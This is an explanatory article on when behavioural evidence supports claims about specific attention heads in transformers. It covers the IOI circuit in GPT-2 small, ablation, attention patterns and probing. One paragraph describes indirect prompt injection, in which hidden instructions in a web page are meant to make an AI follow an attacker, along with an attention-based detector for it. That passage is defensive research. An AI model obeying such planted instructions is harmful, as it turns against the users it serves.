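# When behavioural findings support claims about specific attention heads in transformers

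## Attention heads, circuits and the three levels of claim

An attention head is one of the small parallel units inside each layer of a transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models. It copies information from earlier positions in a text to the current one. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 144 heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers. Researchers still study it because it is small and freely available. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that explains a network's behaviour by its internal computations, have made many claims about what single heads do.

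A behavioural experiment feeds prompts to a model and records the answers. It can show that the model performs a task, and often a good deal about how. But two models with identical inputs and outputs can carry out radically different computations, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*. A statement about a particular head therefore needs evidence beyond the model's behaviour.

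### What a head computes

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers (768 of them in GPT-2 small), and every layer then computes something from these vectors and adds the result back in. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total at each position the residual stream. The stream is just the sum of the original token vector and everything the layers so far have added, and later layers can use the output of earlier ones only through this sum. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix converts the total at the final position into a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then exponentiates each logit and divides it by the sum of the results, which gives probabilities for the next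 token.

Each layer has attention heads and a feed-forward block, or MLP. The MLP processes each position separately, so only the heads move information between positions. If a model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary" because of what the sentence contains, then some head or chain of heads has carried information about the names to the final "to".

To see how a head does this, write $x_i$ for the residual stream at position $i$ as the layer receives it. A head $h$ multiplies the vector at the current position by a query matrix $W_Q^h$, and the vectors at the current and all earlier positions by a key matrix $W_K^h$. The dot product of a query and a key gives a matching score, and softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1:

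$$a^h_{ij} = \operatorname{softmax}_{j \le i}\left(\frac{(W_Q^h x_i)\cdot(W_K^h x_j)}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right)$$

Here $d_h$ is the number of dimensions in which the head works, often 64 or 128, far fewer than the residual stream has. The weights $a^h_{ij}$ are the head's attention pattern for that input. The head then multiplies each position's vector by a value matrix $W_V^h$, takes the average that the weights prescribe, and multiplies the result by an output matrix $W_O^h$:

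$$\text{head}^h_i = \sum_{j \le i} a^h_{ij}\, W_O^h W_V^h x_j$$

Suppose that, at the final "to", a head places weight 0.7 on "Mary", 0.1 on each "John" and 0.1 on the remaining words combined. Its output is then mostly a transformed copy of what the residual stream held at "Mary".

The query and key matrices affect only the attention weights, and the value and output matrices affect only what the head transports. Elhage and colleagues therefore analyse a head as two separable circuits. The QK circuit determines which positions the head takes information from, and the OV circuit determines what information it takes and in what form it adds that information to the residual stream. The word "copying" is therefore imprecise, because a head can place nearly all its attention on "Mary" and pass on only the word's position in the sentence or its grammatical role, without adding anything that would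 favour "Mary" as the next token.

Descriptions of transformers usually stack the outputs of a layer's heads side by side and multiply the stack by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues showed that this is the same as giving each head its own output matrix and adding up the results. For a layer with $H$ heads,

$$\text{Attn}_i = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \text{head}^h_i, \qquad x_i^{\text{new}} = x_i + \text{Attn}_i$$

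after which the feed-forward block adds its own contribution. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, carry the sum through to the end of the model. Since the final residual stream is a sum and the unembedding is linear, each logit is also a sum, with one term for each head, one for each feed-forward block and one for the original token vector. If a head's term adds 2.0 to the logit for "Mary" and 0.5 to the logit for "John", the head has directly put "Mary" 1.5 further ahead.

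The formulas above leave out layer normalisation, which rescales the residual stream before each block and again before the unembedding, so the terms add up exactly only if that scaling is held fixed. The sum also shows only direct contributions. A head in an early layer can have a term close to zero and still matter a great deal because a later head uses its output.

Additivity makes heads convenient units to discuss, because a researcher can remove or replace one and leave the others in place. But additivity is a property of the architecture and holds even in a network with random weights, so it doesn't guarantee that training will put one step of a procedure into one head.

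### A task, its prompts and its measure

The sentence about Mary and John comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), a study of GPT-2 small that much later work has used as its reference case. The task is called indirect object identification (IOI). An opening clause introduces two people, a later clause names one of them again as the giver or speaker, and the model should complete the sentence with the other's name.

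Wang and colleagues generated their prompts from 15 templates, which are sentences with slots to fill, such as "After B and A went to the PLACE, B gave an OBJECT to", where the right completion is A. They filled the name slots from a list of 100 English first names and the other slots from hand-made lists of common words. Every name and word was one token long so that positions would line up across sentences. They also made a version of each template with the first two names swapped, so that a model could not succeed by always choosing the name in a given position.

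The resulting set of prompts, together with how often each kind occurs, is the task distribution, which researchers choose. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) lists this choice as the first step of any search for a circuit, before examining the model's internals. A circuit is a subset of the model's components and connections that a researcher proposes as responsible for the task. The components are usually attention heads and feed-forward blocks, though in the IOI study a component is a head at a particular token position. Since Wang and colleagues averaged their measurements over the template sentences, their findings about a head apply primarily to short sentences with two names, one of which occurs twice. The findings don't establish whether the head does the same in a long passage with five names.

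They measured performance mainly by logit difference, the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. Suppose the model assigns these logits after "John gave a drink to", and ignore the rest of the vocabulary:

| Next token | Logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Mary | 5.0 | 37% |
| John | 2.0 | 2% |
| them | 5.5 | 61% |

The logit difference is 5.0 − 2.0 = 3.0. Because softmax exponentiates the scores, "Mary" is about 20 times as probable as "John" ($e^{3} \approx 20$), whatever the other tokens score. The most likely next token in the example is still "them". Logit difference compares only the two names, which is the choice the IOI task is about, and does not measure whether the model would produce a name at all.

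Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small had a mean logit difference of 3.56 across 100,000 prompts. The model scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time, but gave the right name an average probability of only 49%. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7% for the same model on IOI. The 99.3% and 79.7% figures are compatible because scoring the right name above one chosen alternative is easier than producing the expected token. The statement "GPT-2 small can do IOI" is therefore vague unless the measure is specified.

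### Three claims about one prompt

One can make claims of three kinds about how GPT-2 small handles the Mary and John sentence, and each goes beyond the one before.

A behavioural claim is that the model reliably completes sentences of this kind correctly. The figures above establish this for the template prompts.

A strategy claim is that the model follows a certain rule to reach its answer. Wang and colleagues state one in three steps: find all the names so far, discard any that occur more than once, and output the name that is left. None of these steps refers to a part of the network. A model could also succeed by identifying the subject of the last clause and outputting the other person, without checking for repetition. In every template sentence the repeated name is the subject of the last clause, so both rules give the same answer on the whole task distribution, and the score of 99.3%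 is consistent with either.

A head-level claim assigns the steps to specific heads. In Wang and colleagues' account, some heads detect that "John" has occurred before, and others, including head 9.9 (head 9 in layer 9, counting from zero), copy the remaining name to the output. Further heads pass the signal between these two groups. To say that head 9.9 copies the remaining name is to make three claims, any one of which could be true while another is false: that at the final position its QK circuit puts most of the weight on "Mary", that its OV circuit turns the information there into a vector that raises the logit for "Mary", and that the model's answer depends on this contribution.

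Models can carry out the same strategy with different components, just as they can produce the same behaviour with different strategies. A model could discard the repeated name with one head for each step, with a dozen heads that each do a small part of every step, or with feed-forward blocks that do most of the computation after attention has combined information about the names. It could also use some heads when the names are close together and others when they are far apart. All these models would follow the same rule and pass the same behavioural tests.

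### Marr's levels of analysis

The vision scientist David Marr (1976) drew similar distinctions for the brain in *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*. He described information-processing systems at four levels: the overall computation, the algorithm that carries it out, the mechanisms to which the algorithm is committed, and the basic hardware. His example was the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies. Mathematicians can define it without saying how to compute it. A digital computer obtains it with a serial algorithm, the fast Fourier transform, and a laser with photographic plates obtains it with a parallel optical one. Marr called the levels "only loosely related" and held that the choice of algorithm depends on the problem and the available mechanisms.

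The version that became standard has three levels: computation, algorithm and implementation. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models. It puts the training objective, predicting the next token, at the computational level. Inferring a model's procedure from its systematic errors and other behaviour belongs to the algorithmic level, and studying individual neurons and circuits belongs to the implementation level. Under this scheme, a claim about the strategy a model uses for indirect object identification (IOI) is algorithmic, and a claim about specific heads is about implementation.

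Marr's top level, the computational one, fits less well. It specifies what problem a system solves and what the ideal solution would be, which is more than a record of correct answers. The three kinds of claim about IOI are closer to an older list. Poggio (2012) writes in *The Levels of Understanding framework, revised* that he and Werner Reichardt had distinguished behaviour, algorithms and circuits in their work on the fly's visual system, and that Marr insisted on replacing behaviour with computation. The mismatch at the bottom level is smaller. An attention head is more like what Marr in 1976 called a mechanism, such as an adder or a memory, than like hardware. A language model's hardware is the chip it runs on, and the same heads can run on many chips.

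A trained network also poses a difficulty that a designed machine does not. Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, observe that one can always apply Marr's scheme to it trivially, by calling its vectors the representations and its entire forward computation the algorithm. This description fits every transformer, so it explains nothing about any of them. An informative account at the algorithmic level requires interpreting what the vectors stand for and what the operations accomplish.

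The same gap between levels has come up in the debate over whether language models can explain human language processing. According to *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), the commentators Resnik, Nair and Phillips stress that a model which matches human behaviour at the computational level may still differ from people in algorithm and implementation. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) makes a related distinction between behavioural, representational (what information a model's activations encode) and mechanistic (whether the model causally uses that information) evidence, and finds that behavioural evidence dominates everywhere. The representational category is a useful addition because one might find that the residual stream at the second "John" encodes that the name is a repeat, and still not know which head wrote that information or whether anything later uses it.

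### What depends on the head-level claim

Behavioural evidence is enough for many purposes. Behavioural tests are quick to run and need few resources, and Barez and colleagues regard them as essential for screening and for deciding what deserves closer study. Claims about heads matter when someone wants to intervene on the heads, or to rely on them in situations where nobody has tested the model.

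Monitoring is one such case. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that an AI system will read, hoping the system will obey them. *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) describes Attention Tracker, which detects these attacks from the attention patterns of selected heads. For every head, it computes the attention on the user's instruction as a share of the attention on the instruction and the data together, and it selects the heads for which this share drops substantially when the data contain an attack. A detector like this can work on correlation alone as long as new attacks resemble the ones in its training set. To be confident that it will catch a new kind of attack, we also need a reason to think that these heads help cause the model to turn from the user's instruction to the attacker's.

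Editing a model requires a stronger claim about its heads. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, review work in which researchers suppressed toxic outputs or changed the content of a model's answers by intervening on chosen heads. Someone who switches off a head to remove one behaviour assumes that the behaviour depends on that head, that no other head will take over, and that the head does little else of value. Knowing the model's strategy supports none of these assumptions, because a description of the strategy includes nothing about heads.

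A head-level claim can also predict behaviour that the strategy leaves open. If a sentence introduces "John" and later calls him "Johnny", the strategy "discard the repeated name" does not specify whether this counts as a repetition. But if the heads that detect repetition do so because their QK circuits match only identical tokens, they should not detect "Johnny", and the model should be more likely to answer "John". Running the prompt would test this.

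## What behavioural tests alone can show

To find out which rule a model follows, researchers choose prompts on which the candidate rules give different answers. In a hypothetical task, a model sees a string of letters and predicts the next one. It might find the previous occurrence of the current letter and copy the letter that came after it, output the most frequent letter in the string, or output the letter that has most often followed the current one.

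| Prompt | Copy what followed last time | Most frequent letter | Most frequent successor |
|---|---|---|---|
| D B A B B A | B | B | B |
| A B C C C A | B | C | B |
| A B A B A C D D D D D A | C | D | B |

Even if a model answered a thousand prompts like the top one correctly, we would not know which rule it follows. The bottom prompt separates all three rules. Prompts chosen to separate rules are called diagnostic inputs. In the IOI task, two rules fit every template sentence, but the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary sat down and John gave a drink to" would separate them. Discarding every repeated name leaves no name, whereas choosing the person who is not the subject of the last clause gives "Mary".

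Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024), in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, used the same idea on small transformers that they trained on Markov chains, random sequences in which the probabilities for the next symbol depend only on the current one. Every training sequence came from a new chain, so the model had to estimate the probabilities from the sequence itself. A unigram strategy counts how often each symbol has occurred. The more accurate bigram strategy counts what has followed the current symbol. If symbol $i$ has had $N_i$ successors so far, $c_{ij}$ of them were $j$, and there are $k$ possible symbols, the bigram strategy gives $j$ the probability

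$$\frac{c_{ij}+1}{N_i+k}$$

Suppose there are three symbols, and "2" has followed the current symbol three times out of four. The bigram strategy then gives "2" a probability of (3 + 1)/(4 + 3) = 4/7, or 57%. If "2" makes up only a quarter of the sequence, the unigram strategy gives it about 25%. Edelman and colleagues compared the model's probabilities with those of each strategy during training. The model began by giving all symbols roughly equal probabilities, moved close to the unigram strategy and stayed there for a long time, then switched abruptly to the bigram strategy. Comparing probabilities is more sensitive than comparing top answers, because two strategies can have the same top answer but give it different probabilities.

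Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, drew their training sequences from a fixed set of between 4 and 2,048 chains. The model could therefore also infer which of the training chains a sequence probably came from and use what it had memorised about them. Both this method and estimating everything afresh could use either unigram or bigram counts, giving four candidate algorithms. Shuffling a prompt separates the unigram algorithms from the bigram ones because it keeps the frequencies but destroys the order. Testing on sequences from chains outside the training set separates memory from fresh estimation, since memorised chains are a poor guide to new ones.

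Park and colleagues found that a weighted mixture of the four algorithms reproduced the model's probabilities almost exactly. The weights shifted with the amount of training, the number of chains and the length of the prompt. The strategy that best describes the model can therefore differ between short and long prompts, and a behavioural finding holds for the task distribution researchers tested. The mixture also describes only the model's predictions, so it doesn't show that the network contains four separate mechanisms and blends their results.

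### Reordering and splitting heads

Even if we knew the model's strategy perfectly, we wouldn't know which heads carry it out. The simplest reason is that a layer adds up the outputs of its heads, and the order of addition doesn't matter. If we swapped all the matrices of heads 9.9 and 9.6 in GPT-2 small, the model would give exactly the same output on every prompt. The swap mostly just changes labels, since the same computations still take place under different numbers. But it means that no behavioural test could identify head 9.9 by its number, and that we can't use the number to predict what head 9.9 does in a separately trained model.

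A more serious problem is that heads can divide the same work differently. Suppose two heads in a layer have the same attention pattern $A$. Let $X$ be the matrix whose rows are the residual-stream vectors at each position, and let $W_1$ and $W_2$ be the heads' combined value and output matrices. Their joint output is

$$AXW_1 + AXW_2 = AX(W_1 + W_2)$$

Only the sum of $W_1$ and $W_2$ affects the rest of the model. Imagine two models completing the sentence about Mary and John, in which this pair of heads adds 1.0 to the logit difference and everything else adds 2.0:

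| | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution of head 1 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Contribution of head 2 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Logit difference, intact model | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| After removing head 1 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| After removing head 2 | 3.0 | 2.7 |
| After removing both | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Models P and Q behave identically on every prompt that gives the two heads the same attention pattern, but the statement "of these two heads, only head 1 copies the name" is true of P and false of Q. Ablation, which removes a component's contribution, distinguishes the models, provided that the rest of the model doesn't change to compensate. The researcher has to remove the heads one at a time, because removing both leaves a logit difference of 2.0 in either model. The contributions could also be 3.0 and −2.0, in which case removing head 2 would raise the logit difference to 5.0, and head 2 would appear to work against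 the task.

Two heads in a trained model will rarely have exactly the same pattern, but their jobs can overlap. Elhage and colleagues observe that a head may have a weight of zero for some token only because another head attends to that token and does the same job. They compare this to a regression with correlated variables, where the data do not determine how much of an effect to assign to each variable.

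When the patterns do differ, two mathematical results offer some help. *Equivariant Neural Functional Networks for Transformers* (Tran, Vo and colleagues, 2024) proves that two attention layers with the same output for every possible input have the same heads, provided that the combined query-key matrices within each layer are all different and the matrices have full rank. The heads may still differ in order or in their internal coordinates. For example, doubling a head's queries and halving its keys changes its coordinates but not its output. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for rotary position encodings, which many recent models use to represent the distance between tokens. With these encodings, fewer changes of internal coordinates leave the output the same.

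A layer's complete input-output function determines its heads in nearly all cases. But a behavioural experiment gives only the model's final answers to a finite number of prompts, and those answers also depend on all the other layers. If two heads have nearly the same attention pattern on the prompts tested, different ways of dividing their combined effect between them will produce nearly the same answers.

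*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) describes a case in which ablation helped explain how first-layer heads contributed to the answer when accuracy alone could not. The transformers in this study reached 99.99% accuracy on a task that they had to solve from examples in the prompt. They could have done so whether the first-layer heads added directly to the answer or only supplied information to the second layer. The researchers removed the first-layer heads' direct contribution to the output while holding the second layer's attention patterns and values at their normal settings. Accuracy fell only to 99.98%, so the first-layer heads contributed little directly. The same ablation showed that they did contribute directly earlier in training.

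Behavioural evidence favours a head-level claim only over rivals that predict different behaviour. In Bayesian terms, the data change the odds between two hypotheses by the ratio of the probabilities that each gives to the data. If two models give every answer the same probability, as P and Q do, that ratio stays at 1 however many answers researchers collect. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) treats the issue as one of experimental design. Its key quantity is the "information distance" from a mechanism to the nearest mechanism that would make the claim false. Researchers can estimate this distance from a pilot study and use it to predict, before they test a claim, how much evidence they will need.

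### How many explanations can fit

Testing a model on every possible input can still leave open how it works. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) examined networks small enough to check this. Their main example computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Apart from a little noise added to the inputs, the network's whole behaviour fits in a table with four rows. Many different computations produce that behaviour, such as "A or B, and not both" or "neither both nor none". Méloux and colleagues counted 56 ways of writing XOR with formulas up to three operations deep.

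Researchers trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, then looked for explanations in two ways. First, they ran every possible subnetwork by itself and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. For each one, they looked for logic gates that fit its neurons' activations, and found 535.8 consistent interpretations on average. Then they started from two candidate algorithms and searched for neurons whose activations, when swapped between inputs, changed the output as the algorithm predicted. Both algorithms had perfect fits, 159 in total.

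As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations found rose from 38 to 910,000 with the subnetwork method and from 8 to 3,700 with the algorithm method. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but going beyond about four gates didn't reduce it further.

These were small feed-forward networks with no attention heads, so the counts don't carry over to transformers. The totals also depend on what counts as a separate explanation, since adding one harmless connection to a subnetwork makes a new one. However, Méloux and colleagues had full access to the network's internals and used criteria much stricter than matching behaviour. If thousands of candidates meet those criteria, at least as many must match the behaviour, which is weaker evidence.

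Something similar happens in a real language model. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched GPT-2 for subnetworks that can do the IOI task with all other connections set to zero. After finding one, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections. The two subnetworks had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96. Each ranked the right name above the wrong one in every test sentence. Removing either subnetwork's connections from the full model reduced accuracy to about 46%, slightly worse than guessing.

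Some researchers conclude that a model can have several distinct mechanisms for one task. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) interpret this sort of variety among circuits differently. They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models on a task of copying from a repeated sequence, using common tokens for some circuits and rare tokens for others. The circuits looked specialised for common or rare tokens, but connections found only with one kind of token also helped with other tokens. In every model except the smallest, a core shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of their performance. Bayat Makou and colleagues think the search was picking arbitrarily among interchangeable subnetworks that carry out the same computation. As a check, they trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and answer from memory after another,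 and the same procedure did find two different mechanisms.

The second interpretation seems better supported for copying, because Bayat Makou and colleagues tested each circuit on the other kinds of token. It is less clear which interpretation fits IOI. A subnetwork that succeeds in isolation shows what its parts can do, which may differ from what they do in the full model. Two subnetworks can also share many heads but few of the connections between those heads. On either interpretation, finding a head in one successful subnetwork doesn't establish that the model needs it.

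### When the architecture narrows the choice

Behavioural tests can support a claim about attention heads when the architecture rules out the alternatives. In the simplest case, replacing "Mary" with "Anna" early in a prompt changes the prediction at the final "to". Only attention heads move information between positions, so at least one must be involved, but this test alone doesn't show which of GPT-2 small's 144 heads are.

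A head's structure can also limit what it does alone. Elhage and colleagues describe one such limit in models with a single attention layer and no feed-forward blocks. A head in such a model can learn that "keep … in" is often followed by "mind" and "keep … at" by "bay". How much it attends to "keep" depends on the current word, "in" or "at", but which words it makes more likely depends only on "keep", so it must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". If an earlier "keep" raises the probability of the two correct phrases but not the two wrong ones, no single head is responsible for the whole effect. If it raises all four, the cause could be one head or two heads with the same fault.

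Other limits apply to whole layers. In *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) proved that a one-layer transformer can follow the rule "copy what followed last time" on every sequence of length $n$ only if the product of its number of heads, embedding dimension and bits of precision grows at least in proportion to $n$. A two-layer transformer can do so with one head per layer, a fixed embedding dimension, and precision that grows only with the logarithm of $n$.

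The proof uses sequences such as "0 1 ? 0 0 1 ?". The second, fourth and sixth symbols (1, 0, 1) are data, and the earlier question mark indicates which of them to return, here the 0 that follows it. In a one-layer model, the key at each position depends only on that position and its token, so the attention a data symbol receives can't depend on whether a question mark comes before it. Each head combines all the data into a fixed-size summary that is the same whichever symbol the question mark indicates. If the summaries together hold fewer bits than the data, the model must answer some sequences wrongly.

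If a two-layer model solves the task and neither layer is large enough to solve it alone, then at least one head in each layer contributes. Otherwise the model would amount to a one-layer transformer. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) lists a similar limit on one-layer transformers for recognising correctly nested brackets.

But because of its condition about size, the theorem gives no reason to think that one layer of GPT-2 small couldn't solve the task at the lengths the model handles. The layer has 12 heads with 64 dimensions each, and at 32 bits of precision the product is 24,576, well above the model's limit of 1,024 tokens.

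What happens in training is informative too, though it proves less. The one-layer models that Edelman and colleagues trained never reached the bigram strategy. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, likewise found that one-layer language models never formed induction heads, which are heads that carry out the copying rule. They considered this weak evidence by itself, because one-layer models might differ from deeper ones in many ways. So they tested a more specific explanation, that a head needs keys which reflect both a token and the one before it, and that an ordinary model needs an earlier layer to provide them. They changed the architecture so that each key was a mixture of two,

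$$k_j^{\text{new}} = s\,k_j + (1-s)\,k_{j-1}$$

where training sets $s$ between 0 and 1 separately for each head. With this change, one-layer models did become much better at using earlier text to predict later text.

A model's success on a task does not show that it uses several heads, even if single-head models failed to learn the task in training. When Edelman and colleagues made the next symbol depend on the previous two, models with three heads per layer came close to the best possible predictions, while models with a single head did no better than the bigram strategy. Earlier work had argued that shallow transformers need more heads as the number of relevant previous symbols grows. But *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) cites a construction with three layers and one head per layer that works for any such number, and proves that two layers are also enough.

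Behavioural tests come closest to identifying particular heads when a network has very few of them. Edelman and colleagues showed how two layers with one head each can carry out the bigram strategy. On the string "A B C C C A", the first-layer head copies information about each letter to the next position, so the position of "B" records that "A" came before it. At the final "A", the second-layer head attends to the position with that record and raises the probability of "B". If a network of this size follows the strategy on long strings, both heads must be involved, and they have few other ways to divide the work. Edelman and colleagues still inspected the attention patterns of their trained two-layer model, and found that they matched the construction. GPT-2 small has 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers that could in principle divide the work this way, and copying the right letter is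 equally good evidence for each pair.

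## Reading attention patterns and activations

Since behaviour alone rarely identifies particular heads, researchers can also record where each head attends and what its activations contain while the model runs, without changing anything in the network. These records are easy to get. For example, Lin and Chanin (2026), in *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs*, describe a public website for browsing more than 36,000 heads in 37 models. However, researchers have disagreed for years about what such records mean.

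### Attention as explanation

What a head adds to the residual stream depends on its value and output matrices as well as its attention weights, so the weights alone don't reliably rank the words by importance, though people often read them that way. Suppose that, at the final "to" of the Mary and John sentence, a head places weight 0.8 on "store" and 0.2 on "Mary". If the vector from "store" has no effect on the logit difference, and the vector from "Mary" would add 5.0 at a weight of 1, the head adds 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 5.0 = 1.0 to the logit difference, all of it from "Mary", the word that gets less attention.

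In 2019 researchers argued over whether attention weights explain predictions. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, studied text classifiers that had one attention layer on top of a recurrent network, an older design that reads a text word by word. On film reviews, the rank correlation between a word's attention weight and the prediction's sensitivity to that word was only about 0.37, where 1 is perfect agreement. They could also often replace the weights with very different ones and get nearly the same prediction. One negative review kept its score of 0.01 after they moved the attention from "waste" to "was".

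Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, set the largest attention weight to zero and rescaled the others to sum to 1. In recurrent classifiers that attended to whole sentences, the predicted class stayed the same for at least 85% of documents in each of four datasets. Repetition probably explains some of this, since a classifier can identify the topic of a document with several sentences about sport without using any one of them.

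Wiegreffe and Pinter objected in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) that Jain and Wallace had picked new weights separately for each text, without a trained model that would produce them. They trained whole models to match the original predictions while attending differently. This worked, but the weights couldn't differ as much as Jain and Wallace's had. They then gave various sets of weights to a simpler classifier that saw each word without its context. When it had to detect diabetes from hospital records, its F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) was 0.75 with the original weights, 0.50 with weights from an imitating model and 0.40 with equal weights. The original weights therefore carried information about which words were useful. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that attention can offer a plausible explanation of a prediction without being the one faithful account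 of it. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) proposed using input saliency methods instead to find which words matter, since they were designed for that purpose.

These classifiers weren't transformers, and the debate was about which words matter, whereas a head-level claim is about what one head among many does. But one of the problems also applies to transformers. A recurrent network mixes information from the whole text into the vector at each word, so attention to "waste" may not be attention to the meaning of "waste". When Jain and Wallace used a network that processed each word separately, the correlation on film reviews rose to about 0.65. Transformers also mix information across positions, so after the first layer, the vector a head attends to can contain information from other tokens as well as the one at that position.

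### One task, many patterns

In *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) proved that a two-layer transformer can continue strings of nested brackets, such as "( [ ] )", while attending equally to every position. This is surprising because each closing bracket must match the most recent one still open, so one would expect a head to attend to that open bracket. Instead, the first layer can mark each bracket with its depth, and the second-layer head can produce opposite vectors for the two brackets of a matching pair. In "( [ ]", the vectors for "[" and "]" cancel, which leaves "(", and a feed-forward block can work out that the next closing bracket must be ")". The transformer needs this head to solve the task, even though the head's attention pattern contains no information about the brackets.

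Ordinary training also produced varied patterns. Wen and colleagues trained models with one head per layer from 40 random starting points and compared their second-layer patterns on a string of 16 brackets. The models were at least 97% accurate, but the average squared difference between two models' patterns was 2.20, not far below the 2.85 for randomly generated patterns. Wen and colleagues also proved that two transformers can match exactly on any one chosen weight matrix and still compute different functions, so looking at weights instead of attention doesn't necessarily help.

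The expected pattern does sometimes appear. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained models of the same size on a version of the task with more bracket types and deeper nesting. At a closing bracket, the second-layer head placed about 98% or more of its attention on the matching opening bracket. Blocking attention to that position reduced accuracy on distant pairs by 97 percentage points in the harder versions of the task, compared with 1.4 points for a random position. They repeated the test on English-like sentences in which a verb had to agree with its subject. Blocking attention from the verb to the subject reduced accuracy to chance in three of four trained models, so the fourth must have had another way to get the information.

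A sharp, sensible attention pattern is a good reason to suspect that a head is involved in a behaviour, and some patterns predict behaviour across many separately trained models. The lack of such a pattern is poor evidence that a head is not involved, as the uniform-attention solution shows. In Sharma and colleagues' experiment, blocking the connection established that the models relied on it.

### What probes can decode

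Attention weights don't show what information a head moves. To find out what an activation contains, researchers often train a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts some property from the activation. For the IOI task, a probe might take the residual stream at the second "John" and predict whether the name has occurred before. If it succeeds on new sentences, the property can be decoded from the activation.

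But the probe may have learned the task itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested this with parts of speech. For comparison, they made a control task in which they gave every word a random label that stayed the same wherever the word occurred. These labels have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can only memorise them. They defined a probe's selectivity as

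$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The more complex probe was practically no better at the real task but much better at memorising, so its 97.3% accuracy is weaker evidence that the network represents parts of speech in an accessible form.

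Selectivity doesn't show whether the network uses the information. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained recurrent networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentences in the past tense. Tense was useless for this task because it never varied. A probe could still predict the tense of new sentences from one network with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% for a network trained on mixed tenses and 50% for guessing. Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors the networks started with. With random word vectors, accuracy in a similar comparison fell from 82% to 61%.

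The same gap exists in language models. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, examined a probe that reads truthfulness from the residual stream of Google's Gemma-2-9B. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few "features" from a large learned set, where each feature is a direction in the residual stream. They then removed groups of features while the model judged statements true or false. Removing features that mattered both to the probe and to the model's output changed up to 27% of the answers. Removing the same number of features that mattered mainly to the probe changed about 6%, and removing random features changed 1%.

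Information can also affect a model's answer while being hard to decode. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) describes image transformers that count objects. In the middle layers, activations at the objects influenced the answer even though probes could barely read the count from them. In the final layer, probes could easily read the count from the activations at the objects, but those activations no longer affected the answer.

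Probing the residual stream also doesn't show which head, if any, wrote the information. Probing a head's own output avoids this problem, but some heads have decodable outputs and still don't produce the expected effect when researchers move their activations into another prompt. Models can also use information indirectly. In Sharma and colleagues' bracket models, probes could read nesting depth from the residual stream, but removing the directions they found had almost no effect on accuracy. Interventions on the queries and keys nevertheless suggested that this information helped determine where the second-layer head attended.

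### QK attribution

Given that a head attends to a certain word, one would like to know what about the word attracts it. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, developed a method for this called QK attribution. Before softmax, and without the scaling factor, a head's score for attending from position $i$ to position $j$ is

$$s_{ij} = (W_Q x_i)\cdot(W_K x_j) = x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j, \qquad W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K$$

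A sparse autoencoder approximates each residual-stream vector as a sum of features. Let feature $a$ have direction $f_a$, activation $\alpha_a$ at the query position and activation $\beta_a$ at the key position. Multiplying out the sums gives

$$s_{ij} = \sum_{a,b} \alpha_a\, \beta_b\, \left(f_a^\top W_{QK}\, f_b\right) + \text{terms for biases and approximation error}$$

Each term in the sum pairs one feature at the query with one at the key, so a researcher can list the pairs that contribute most.

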